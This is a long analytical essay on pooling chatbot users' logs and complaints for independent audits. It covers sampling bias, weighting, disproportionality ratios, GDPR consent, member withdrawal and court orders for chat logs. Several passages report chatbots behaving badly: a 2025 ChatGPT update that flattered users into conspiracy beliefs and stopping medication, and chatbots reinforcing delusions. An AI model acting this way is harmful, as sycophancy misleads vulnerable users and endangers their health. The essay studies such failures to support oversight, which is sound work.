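A larger pool reduces random error but doesn't make its members more representative of all users. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and has harmed 1% of them, or 10,000 people. If 10% of the harmed users and 2% of the others join the pool, it has 1,000 harmed members and 19,800 others. Harmed users then make up 4.8% of the pool, nearly five times their share of all users.

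In general, if a share h of users has suffered harm and those users are r times as likely to join, their share of the pool is:

hr ÷ (hr + 1 − h)

With h at 1% and r at 5, this again gives 4.8%. The usual margin of error for a pool of this size would give a range of about 4.5% to 5.1%, which looks precise but is far from the true figure. Doubling the membership would narrow the range but leave it centered on 4.8%.

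The pool can also understate the rate of harm. If people who had harmful conversations were ashamed of them and only a fifth as likely as others to join, the pool would show 0.2%. A steward usually doesn't know r, and it may differ between harms. People might be eager to report a wrong dose but reluctant to share a conversation about suicide.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) made a rare comparison between a volunteer collection, WildChat, and a provider's own records. Hicke was an intern at Microsoft, where Tomlinson works. They followed about 12,000 users of the company's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024, sampling randomly from every level of activity, from people who used the chatbot on a single day to those who used it on 50 or more. When they ran the same analysis on WildChat, even its occasional users resembled Copilot's heaviest ones. WildChat also contained many identically worded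 prompts, which suggests that people were using the free service to process text in bulk.

Part of the gap must come from the products, since people open a chatbot attached to a search engine to look things up. Looking up simple facts made up about half of Copilot tasks at the end of the study and a sixth of WildChat's. Hicke and Tomlinson also attribute the gap to the way people reached WildChat, through a site popular with AI developers, and conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use.

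Anthropic's *enabling independent research* makes the opposite complaint, that public datasets "skew toward more casual use". Both may be right, since WildChat's users could be unusually expert compared with people who use a search engine's chatbot and unusually casual compared with Claude's users, many of whom are programmers. No single correction would make a volunteer pool representative, because the bias depends on which population the auditor wants to describe.

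### What weighting can repair

Weighting corrects for known differences between a pool and the population. Suppose heavy users make up 60% of the members who share logs but 20% of the chatbot's users. Among these members, 10% of heavy users and 2% of light users have received a dangerous answer. The raw rate for the pool is 6.8%. If the auditor gives each heavy user a weight of one-third and each light user a weight of two, to match each group's share of the chatbot's users, the rate falls to 3.6%.

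Because the correction counts some members six times as much as others, 1,000 members provide about as much precision as 600 equally weighted ones. The correction also needs an outside source for the true proportions. Surveys can supply figures for age, sex and perhaps how often people use a chatbot, but the provider has the best figures for its own users.

The larger limitation is that weighting assumes heavy users in the pool are like heavy users outside it. If harmed people are five times as likely to join within every age group and at every level of use, weighting by age and use leaves the 4.8% unchanged. The auditor would have to weight by harm itself, which requires knowing the proportion of all users who have been harmed, and that is what the auditor is trying to find out. Weighting also can't make up for groups that are missing from the pool entirely. If no member uses the chatbot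 through an employer's account, weighting can't show how it behaves at work.

A steward can do more during recruitment. MINT Research describes a study of the social network X in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues used quotas to match their 715 participants to a target mix of ethnicity, gender and party. A steward could set similar quotas for age and use. It could also count only conversations that take place after a member joins, which would exclude any bad answer that led them to join. This would remove much of the exaggeration but not all of it, because someone who takes several medicines has more reason to join and more chances to receive dangerous advice.

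### Findings a pool can support

Pooled logs are most useful for showing that a failure happens at all. One genuine conversation is enough, however unusual the member who supplied it. The auditor would check the text against the provider's page through a share link, look at any custom instructions, and ask the question again. Logs are especially useful for finding mistakes that users don't notice. In the Rutgers panel, only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%. The woman with the sore knee had no reason to question the answer she received, because it was confident and gave a normal dose.

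Auditors can also compare results over time if they follow the same people. If dangerous answers to the same members doubled after an update, something changed for those members, even if neither rate applies to anyone else. Comparing this month's members with last month's is much riskier. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot use as a whole changed about three times as much as individual habits did, largely because newcomers used it differently from earlier adopters. Use also varies by season. School questions in the Rutgers panel rose in late August and fell by half over the winter break, so a homework audit that compared September with December could mistake the effect of the holidays for the effect of an update. The auditor can reduce this problem by sending the old questions to the new version, although the test would lack each member's stored history.

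A pool can test some of a provider's claims without estimating a rate for all users. If the provider says that its chatbot never recommends ibuprofen to someone who has mentioned warfarin, one verified conversation refutes the claim. Claims about frequency require more evidence. Suppose the provider says that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the pool's 100,000 conversations contain 12 such failures, each from a different member. The provider will object that people who have experienced the failure are more likely to join the pool. For that to explain the result, the failure would have to be at least 12 times as common in the pool as among all users, or about six times after allowing for chance. The auditor can then judge whether selection that strong is plausible. Kireyev used similar reasoning to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn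 the findings on refusals.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* applied part of its classification scheme to 10,000 WildChat conversations, which Anthropic provided, and to Claude conversations. A cooperating provider and a steward could similarly run one classifier on both the pool and a random sample of all traffic to measure the pool's bias directly.

Without that help, estimates of population rates remain weak, and differing definitions make them more uncertain. The Rutgers researchers report that 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health and medicine. A classifier applied to every conversation, using a broader definition of health that included emotional support, put the share at 22%. The broader definition more than doubles the number of health conversations, and the rate of dangerous advice could rise or fall substantially depending on how safe the additional conversations were.

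Causes are even harder to measure. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who used Copilot more often also completed more of their tasks. This is weak evidence that practice helps, because when the researchers followed individuals, they found that frequent users had differed from the start and most people barely changed. Kireyev's method gets closer to identifying a cause because the model itself provides something like random assignment. Chatbot updates usually reach users without random assignment, and the provider may change the model, its instructions and its filters on the same day.

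## What pooled complaints can show

People who complain have already decided that something went wrong, which saves an auditor from searching thousands of ordinary conversations. A complaint can also describe what happened after the chat. But complaints alone can't give a failure rate, because forty complaints could come from a chatbot with a thousand users or one with ten million.

### From complaint to referral

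Suppose the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin ends up in hospital with a stomach bleed, and a doctor explains the cause. She now has a reason to complain about an answer that seemed fine when she read it.

The steward's form would ask which product the member used, when, what it told her and what happened next. A long form puts people off, but a short one may omit details an investigator needs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but had no separate field for its version, or for whether the user had reached it through a website or another company's product. Developers told the researchers they needed these details to fix a fault. A steward could take some of them from the member's exported data.

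Some complaints need different handling from the start. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, so the form that Longpre and colleagues designed asks about such material in the first step and directs the person to the proper authorities. A steward should also have someone read complaints about self-harm the same day, in case the person is still in danger.

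The woman should attach the conversations from both March and May. People often supply much less. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) uses screenshots that Replika users had posted on Reddit. The 2,123 exchanges in the final dataset averaged seven messages each, so they would rarely reveal what someone had told a chatbot two months earlier.

A woman and her daughter might both report the same bleed. If both attach the same conversation, its message identifiers will match, and the steward can count one event. Without a transcript, the steward has to compare other details. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* (Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues, 2026) screened European drug reports for duplicates by case number and then by age group, sex, date, drug and reaction. If forty members each report a missing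 warning, their reports are not duplicates, however similar the wording, and merging them would destroy the evidence of a pattern.

The steward then has to classify the complaint. Ren and colleagues had 20 AI models sort the Replika exchanges into eight kinds of harm and a harmless category. The models' accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. They did better on explicit content than on manipulation, and often flagged harmless exchanges. Even 86% may be too high, because the human annotator looked at the models' answers before choosing the final labels. When a pool has a few hundred serious complaints, a person can check each one.

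To verify the complaint, an auditor would recreate the March and May conversations and see whether the chatbot omits the warning again. The chatbot's answers vary, so the auditor would need to repeat the test many times. If the chatbot omits the warning one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five attempts will all include it. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to 4%. Even a long run of answers with the warning doesn't disprove the complaint, since the provider may have updated the chatbot since then. The steward should therefore record separately whether the transcript is genuine and whether the auditor could reproduce the answer.

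The steward can refer the case to the provider to fix the fault, to an auditor to test how widespread it is, or to a regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, users can mandate an organisation to complain to their national regulator for them, though only about services the Act covers.

Forwarding complaints one at a time can miss a larger problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in these complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same data (*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, 2025). By contrast, analysts at VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, look for side effects that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine.

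### Comparing complaints without counting users

Drug regulators rarely know how many people took a drug, so they compare the mix of reports about it with the mix for other drugs. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard methods. A steward can use them by replacing drugs with providers and side effects with types of complaint.

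Suppose the pool has received 2,000 complaints about several chatbots:

| | Self-harm complaints | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other providers | 60 | 1,540 | 1,600 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of provider A's complaints that concern self-harm by the same share for everyone else:

(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (60 ÷ 1,600) = 10% ÷ 3.75% = 2.67

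By one common rule, a ratio of 2 or more deserves attention if it is based on at least three reports and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if provider and type of complaint were unrelated. Here it is about 25, so provider A easily meets the rule.

This doesn't mean that provider A's users are 2.67 times as likely to come to harm, because the ratio doesn't account for how many users each provider has. If provider A had 10 million users and the others had 40 million between them, provider A would have four self-harm complaints per million users and the others would have 1.5. If provider A had 40 million users and the others had 10 million, the table and the ratio would be the same, but provider A would have one complaint per million users and the others would have six.

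Unrelated complaints also affect the ratio. If an outage at provider A led to 400 more complaints about lost chats, its ratio would fall to 1.33, even though the number of self-harm complaints would still be 40. A steward could reduce this problem by leaving out complaints about outages and billing.

A high ratio may also reflect who uses a product. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found disproportionate reporting of suicidal thoughts for semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, but not after excluding people who also took antidepressants. A companion chatbot that attracts lonely or depressed people could similarly have a high share of self-harm complaints even if it responded well to those users.

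In the more recent study by Scavone and colleagues, 141 of 9,423 reports about semaglutide for weight management concerned suicide or self-injury, compared with 47 of 8,360 for tirzepatide, a rival drug. The reporting odds ratio, a closely related measure, was 2.69, almost the same as provider A's figure. Yet European and US regulators have not found that these drugs cause suicidal behaviour, and Scavone and colleagues say their result doesn't establish this either.

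Cutroneo and colleagues treat such ratios as a first screen, and clinicians then read the individual reports. For provider A, that would mean reading the 40 complaints and their transcripts to see whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm, missed warning signs or responded reasonably to someone already in crisis.

### When the news prompts complaints

If a television programme covers a death linked to provider A's chatbot, and 40 more people send the steward self-harm complaints about the chatbot, provider A will have 80 such complaints out of 440, or 18.2%. Its ratio will rise to 4.85 even though the chatbot has not changed.

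Something similar happened in New Zealand after the government moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted an average of six adverse reaction reports a month before any news coverage and 79 a month while television news was covering the switch. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug. The monthly counts can't distinguish this effect from increased reporting by patients who already had symptoms and learned from the news that they could report them.

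A steward with transcripts can check when each conversation took place. If most of the 40 new complaints concern conversations from before the broadcast, the broadcast led more people to complain, and the ratio should not count as evidence that the chatbot got worse. The steward could publish the ratio with and without the complaints made after the broadcast.

Public complaints are still worth keeping as evidence. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. Dai and colleagues recount that users posted examples on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The publicity exposed a fault that the company's own tests had missed. A fault such as a missing drug warning is much less likely to get this attention, because it affects fewer people and doesn't produce funny, shocking screenshots.

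### Failures that users do not signal

Complaints depend on users noticing a problem. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined how often users show any sign of noticing. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after excluding immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. AI models first marked signals in each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration or the chatbot contradicting itself. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the signals and judged whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing the failure.

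The model found a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in another 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

The 79% needs careful interpretation because the definition of failure is broad and includes plausible answers that missed what the user wanted. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 94% of the judgments in a test on 10,000 conversations, but both models can be wrong in the same way. More importantly, in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is a better guide to how often people stay silent about a failure when they continue the conversation.

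The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object.

The woman with the sore knee said nothing to the chatbot but complained after her hospital stay, while many people who grumble to a chatbot will never fill in a form. The study therefore doesn't give a complaint rate, but it does indicate which failures a complaint pool will tend to miss. Visible failures were especially common in software development, where users can run the code and often know enough to spot a mistake, whereas medical advice is harder to check.

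Complaints can fall while a chatbot gets worse. If an update made wrong answers more convincing, fewer people would notice them. A steward should not treat a lack of complaints about drug interactions as evidence that the chatbot's advice on them is safe.

Complaints are more useful for deciding what to look for in the logs. After confirming the woman's complaint, the steward could search for other conversations that involve both a blood thinner and a painkiller. At the rate assumed earlier, full logs from all 20,000 members would contain about 400 such conversations a month. A pharmacist could read all of them, including those from members who never suspected a problem. The steward would still need to check random samples of the logs for failures that no complaint had suggested.

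### Existing channels in 2026

People can already report AI failures to developers, to security bodies such as the US agency CISA, and to public databases such as the AI Incident Database. Of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many researchers did not know which channels existed or which one to use. OpenAI's content-reporting form, probably the closest of the 12 to an ordinary complaint form, did not share reports with other organisations or offer a route to public disclosure.

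FLARE-AI, a form built by Longpre and colleagues, is meant to connect these channels. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security bodies and databases. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting. By default it stores nothing, which protects the people who use it but means it can't be used to find patterns across reports. Analysts who combine the receiving databases would also have to remove duplicate reports.

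Many entries in public incident databases come from the news, which gives these databases a different weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that they capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two databases that define an incident as a single event, and notes that harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear in them.

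Delusions that develop over weeks of conversation are a harm of this kind. Users have described them on Reddit and to journalists, as in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. The Human Line Project, a support group founded in 2025, gathers accounts from people who say that chatbots harmed them or their relatives. One analysis of the conversations themselves, described in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This is stronger evidence than personal accounts alone because it doesn't depend on memory. But an analysis of people who had delusions can't show how many users develop them.

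### How companies receive user reports

A well-documented complaint may achieve little if the provider ignores it. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI products. The interviewees valued users because their own teams had blind spots. For example, developers who did not speak a language could not tell when a translation was offensive. Some interviewees also used complaints to win internal arguments, because a customer's bad experience could persuade managers who had not been convinced by a chart.

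Managers also wanted numbers. When one interviewee could not say what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive". But averaging the reports could hide the problem. If 38 people find a sentence harmless and the 39th recognises it as an insult to her community, a majority vote discards the one useful report.

Companies also gave more attention to some people than to others. One interviewee said that a complaint from a large group at a major research institute would take priority over one from a single community college user, because "it's all about [the] yelling power". Other interviewees feared bad publicity, and one thought a user's audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

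These interviews are several years old, and all 12 people had chosen to work with users, so their colleagues may have been less receptive. Later work has tried to make user reports easier to act on. *WeAudit* (2025), for instance, presents a tool that guides users through an audit and organises their findings for the people who build the product. A steward could similarly help by sending a provider the number of complaints and a few full transcripts, including unusual ones. Forty complaints would also be harder to ignore if they came through one organisation rather than from forty separate people.

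### What a fiduciary body could add

A steward knows who its members are, while a public complaint form records only the people who complain. The steward can therefore make some comparisons that complaints alone would not support. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use a group's share of the reports to infer that it suffers more harm than average. The method needs the group's share of all users and an upper limit on how much more readily its members report harm than users in general. If a group's share of reports is β times its share of users, and its members report each harm at most b times as readily as users in general, its rate of harm is at least β ÷ b times the average.

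Suppose people who take blood thinners make up 5% of the pool and send 15% of the complaints about dangerous health advice. Their share of complaints is three times their share of members, so β is 3. If they are at most 1.5 times as likely as other members to complain about a dangerous answer, they receive dangerous answers at least twice as often as the average member.

The conclusion depends on the 1.5, which is an assumption. If people on blood thinners were three times as likely to complain, the extra complaints would be no evidence of extra harm. Someone using an outside complaints database would have to guess the figure. A steward could check it by reading a sample of logs from both groups and comparing the share of dangerous answers that led to a complaint, though the result would apply only to members.

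Dai and colleagues point out that an outside body which collects reports usually knows almost nothing beyond what they contain and can't fix the product. Logs would give the steward more information but wouldn't let it fix the product. It could at least follow up on a case it has referred, for example by repeating the test when the provider announces a fix and telling the woman whether it worked.

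A duty of loyalty would also limit what the steward could do with her complaint. A campaign group might want to publicise the first confirmed hospital case immediately. But if she had asked only for help getting the chatbot corrected, the steward would have to ask her before publicising her case, even if her story would put far more pressure on the provider than a table of ratios.

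## Consent, confidentiality and people who never agreed

When the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin joins the pool, she hands over the bad answer along with the rest of her history, which may include her debts, her daughter's name and a question about her brother's drinking. She can consent to sharing what concerns her, but nobody has asked her brother. A court could also later order the steward to give the whole history to someone she never chose.

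### What a member can agree to

Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed, unambiguous and freely given. A form that asked members to share their chats "to make AI better" would be too vague. A valid form would explain that auditors will test whether chatbots give unsafe health advice, what the auditors will see and how long they will keep it. If someone later wanted to study political bias, the steward would have to ask members for consent again.

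Researchers have more latitude. One of the GDPR's recitals states that they often can't name every purpose in advance, and that people may therefore consent to an area of scientific research that follows recognised ethical standards. A university study of chatbot safety would probably fit. An audit by a commercial firm, or one meant to support a lawsuit, might not count as scientific research, so the form should include a separate consent option for each of those uses.

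Health data generally needs explicit consent, as does information about someone's religion, politics, ethnic origin or sex life. Almost any long chat history contains some of this, so the steward should ask every member for explicit consent. It could also show each member a list of the topics in her history and let her remove some before uploading. She would then know better what she was sharing, but the audit might miss some of the AI system's worst advice.

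A provider's settings can also defeat a member's wishes. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and screens of five chatbot services and found that in at least two, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a user's opt-out from model training for the whole conversation. A steward should therefore collect ratings on its own website, because members who mark bad answers inside the chatbot could give the provider conversations they had meant to withhold.

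Children complicate consent further. In the EU, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 where national law allows it. Below that age, a parent must agree. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six American developers and found that four appeared to train their models on children's chats. A parent who approves a donation of chats may expect to read them, and the child may have been writing about the parent. A steward could require both parent and child to agree and never show the parent the chats. It would be simpler to start with adult donors and have auditors test the chatbot with invented child users, provided that nobody presents the adult results as covering children.

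### What chatbot users find acceptable

A consent form can be valid even if most people dislike what it permits. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a paper by Tran, Lu and colleagues at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about sharing chats. About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT.

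Each person then read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was. The researchers randomly varied seven details: who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, the purpose, the subject of the chats, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained personal details.

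Only three factors made a detectable difference to the rating. Collecting data without telling the user lowered it by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in personal details lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymise lowered it by 1.4. The type of recipient (a university, a hospital or an insurance company) made no detectable difference, nor did the purpose (studying AI's risks or personalising advertising). With all three safeguards, the estimated rating for the study's baseline scenario was about 41, still below the neutral point of 50. Without any of them, it would have been about 34.

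A steward therefore can't count on a good cause to persuade people. The survey is weaker evidence about a pool that people choose to join, because none of the scenarios included one. Participants also judged 30 nearly identical paragraphs and may have stopped noticing details such as the recipient. The result on consent is less clear than it looks, because telling users about the collection scored almost the same as asking them first, and "asked for consent" leaves open whether they agreed. Finally, 41 is an average of widely varying ratings, and a pool needs only a willing minority.

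### Deciding for 20,000 people

A trustee probably can't make all these decisions for members under the GDPR, which defines consent as an expression of the person's own wishes. The trustee can refuse an auditor or give the auditor less than the members have agreed to, but can't give more.

Members could agree in advance to a defined class of audits, such as tests by non-profit bodies of the health advice chatbots give. The trustee would approve each project within that class, announce it two weeks ahead and leave out anyone who objected. This would keep the sample much larger than asking every member to consent to each project. If only 30% of members replied to each request, 20,000 potential participants would shrink to 6,000, and those who replied may use chatbots differently from those who didn't. But silence does not count as consent under the GDPR, so advance notice works only for projects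 that the original consent form covers. The form should also cover what happens to the chats if the steward goes bankrupt.

### When a member leaves

Members can withdraw consent at any time, and leaving must be as easy as joining. The steward's earlier use of their data remains lawful.

Suppose an auditor reads the 400 conversations from one month that involve both a blood thinner and a painkiller. The chatbot failed to give the necessary warning in eight of them, or 2%. After the auditor publishes this result, a member who supplied ten of the conversations, including two of the eight failures, leaves the pool.

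| Material | What the steward and auditor should do |
|---|---|
| Her conversations | Delete every copy, including the auditor's |
| Labels and notes filed under her member code | Delete them, or make them truly anonymous |
| A quotation from her chat in the report | Remove it from their own copies and ask others to do the same |
| The published result, 8 out of 400 | Keep it, because it identifies nobody |
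| A test question inspired by her chat | Keep it if it contains none of her details |
| Proof that she consented and later left | Keep the minimum needed to answer a complaint |

Anyone who repeats the analysis will now find six failures in 390 conversations, or 1.5%. The provider could present the difference as an error. To prevent this, the steward could have a second auditor check the result before publication and afterwards publish a running count of the conversations members have withdrawn.

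A finding that rests on one conversation is harder to confirm later, because the member who owns the conversation may leave and a fresh test may not reproduce the failure. Two auditors should therefore examine the conversation while it is still in the pool and sign a description of the failure that doesn't identify the member.

Under the GDPR, the right to erasure doesn't apply to data used for research if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing ten conversations out of 400 would hardly qualify, though losing the only example of a failure might. A steward relying on this exception would have to establish a legal basis other than consent from the start and tell members about it. It couldn't promise people when they joined that they could leave, then change the basis when they did.

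Leaving the pool also does not affect the provider's records. Christakis reports that a provider can keep chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years after the user deletes them.

### People in other people's chats

The brother in the woman's history may be easy to recognise even without his name. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a Techdirt commentary from November 2025, discusses a conversation that Washington Post reporters found in a collection of 93,000 chats. A user had asked for help getting justice, and ChatGPT drafted a complaint to a senior police officer. The chat included the names of the user's children, according to the Post, so removing the account details would have done little to hide the family.

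The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, which probably covers the woman when she asks a chatbot about her brother. It does apply to a steward that collects her chats for audits, so the steward needs a legal basis for holding the brother's data. The woman can't give explicit consent to share his health details. National research laws may allow it, with safeguards, but otherwise the steward might have to remove those details. The steward would normally also have to inform the brother, but it could reasonably claim the exception for disproportionate effort, because it would have to identify him first.

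Software on the member's device could replace names with descriptions such as "my brother" and drop conversations that are mainly about someone else's health. But dropping those conversations would damage a health audit, because they include parents asking about their children's fevers and carers asking about other people's tablets. A wrong dose could be especially dangerous for a small child or a frail parent. Where the law permits, it would be better to remove the names and let auditors read these conversations under close control.

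### Inferences about people outside the pool

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual consent does not address most of what makes data valuable and dangerous. Organisations collect one person's data largely to learn about similar people. In one of her examples, the police use a photograph of one man's tattoo to infer that another man with a similar tattoo belongs to a gang, and the first man's consent does not protect the second.

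The same could happen with a pool of chats. An analyst might find that people who ask certain questions late at night often stop taking their antidepressants soon after. An insurer could then use this pattern to assess customers who had never heard of the pool. Any one member could leave in protest, but that would barely change the pattern.

Individual consent can also block useful projects. Someone who takes no medicines has little to gain from an audit of drug warnings and may not contribute, even though her conversations would help show how often the chatbot gives unnecessary warnings. Viljoen proposes making decisions about data collectively and democratically, so that people can weigh the effects on everyone. A cooperative could do some of this. For example, its members could forbid anyone to use the pool to predict an individual's health, even if each of them would have accepted a fee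 to allow it.

However, a cooperative's members could make a collective decision that harms outsiders, such as voting to sell insurers the pattern about antidepressants. The steward's duty of loyalty wouldn't prevent this, because it protects members. Outsiders need a rule in the founding documents, or a law, that the members can't simply vote away.

An auditor checking whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups differently needs to know which members belong to which group. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, note that asking people directly gives them the most control and probably produces the most accurate answers, but many decline to answer. Software can guess the missing answers, but it makes more errors and gives people no say. Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that collecting such data can expand surveillance, misrepresent groups and take away their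 power to define unfair treatment. One remedy they consider is giving affected groups a part in governing the data. For the pool, this could mean letting a patients' association or community group reject an audit design before the steward approves it, whether or not the people it represents are members.

### Court orders for chat logs

A steward's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a court. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In July 2025 they asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and OpenAI offered 20 million without personal details, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later resisted handing over all 20 million, but a magistrate judge ordered it to do so. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed that December, OpenAI told the district judge that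 without prompt intervention it would have to prepare to release the logs, probably within days.

The district judge upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He considered the users' privacy, but relied on the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that limits how the parties can use the logs. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Nobody had asked or notified the users, a complaint made in the Techdirt commentary. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample of 20 million left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise account chats. In early November 2026, the publishers were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in the wider case, according to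 Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

A pool could face similar demands. If the woman sued the provider over her stomach bleed, the provider might ask the pool for her whole history and for every similar case the auditor had found. American courts can order outsiders to a lawsuit to produce relevant records, though they can also narrow a demand that is too burdensome. Litigants might be especially likely to seek a pool's records because the steward has already sorted the conversations and marked the failures. Leaving the chats on members' devices would help only partly, since courts can find that a steward controls records it has a legal right to obtain.

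Courts have overridden promises of confidentiality in research before. Researchers working with Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep each interview secret until the speaker died. American courts still ordered the college to give some of the interviews to investigators acting for the British police, although an appeals court greatly reduced the number.

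The surest way for a steward to protect people is to hold less data about them. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), the University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that companies that care about privacy shouldn't keep data longer than they need it. A steward could delete raw chats a few months after each audit, but then nobody could recheck the original evidence. The steward would also have to stop deleting relevant records once it expected a lawsuit. In 2025 the court in the copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and a steward under a similar order might be unable to erase the records of a member who had left.

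### Police searches and fiduciary privilege

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, people traditionally lost this protection for information they voluntarily gave to someone else. *Data Intermediaries* (Askin, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) traces the doctrine to 1970s Supreme Court rulings on bank records and dialled phone numbers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to records of a phone's movements over 127 days.

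The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's location history from Google, even though he had let Google collect it. The official summary of the ruling compares location histories with emails and documents that users store on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. Police can still seek a warrant for this data. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) describes the ruling's limits.

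Chat histories look at least as private as location histories, so *Chatrie* gives users a good argument against a warrantless search. The argument may be weaker for the copy of their chats that they contribute to a pool. One of the Court's reasons was that users hadn't shared their location in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. Members of a pool do want auditors to see and use their chats, so they would have to argue that they agreed only to that limited use and kept their rights against any other use.

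A fiduciary duty might strengthen that argument. In his *Carpenter* dissent, Justice Gorsuch compared data held by a company to a car left with a valet, who may park it but not lend it to a friend. Askin and colleagues build on this to propose that a data fiduciary should "stand in the shoes" of its members and assert their constitutional rights. This is not current law, and it would not protect members' data from a newspaper's demand in a civil case, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government.

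Fiduciary status doesn't create a legal privilege either. The law specifically protects what clients tell their lawyers, but trustees and financial advisers can owe strict loyalty and still have to produce records. A loyal steward would, however, have to defend members by challenging excessive demands, notifying members where the law allowed it and asking the court to restrict who could read the chats.

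Certificates of confidentiality, which the National Institutes of Health and other agencies issue, give some health research in the United States stronger protection. With some exceptions, they bar researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. An audit of dangerous medical advice might qualify if its designers set it up as health research, but a general complaints service probably would not.

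### Privacy protections and rare failures

Redaction software removes names and other identifying details, but it can miss some of them and can also delete evidence by removing too much. If one in ten of the pool's two million monthly conversations contained somebody's name, a tool that caught 99% of those names would still leave names in 2,000 conversations a month. If the tool also mistook 10% of drug names for personal details, both drug names would remain in only 81% of the conversations about a blood thinner and a painkiller, reducing 400 useful cases to 324.

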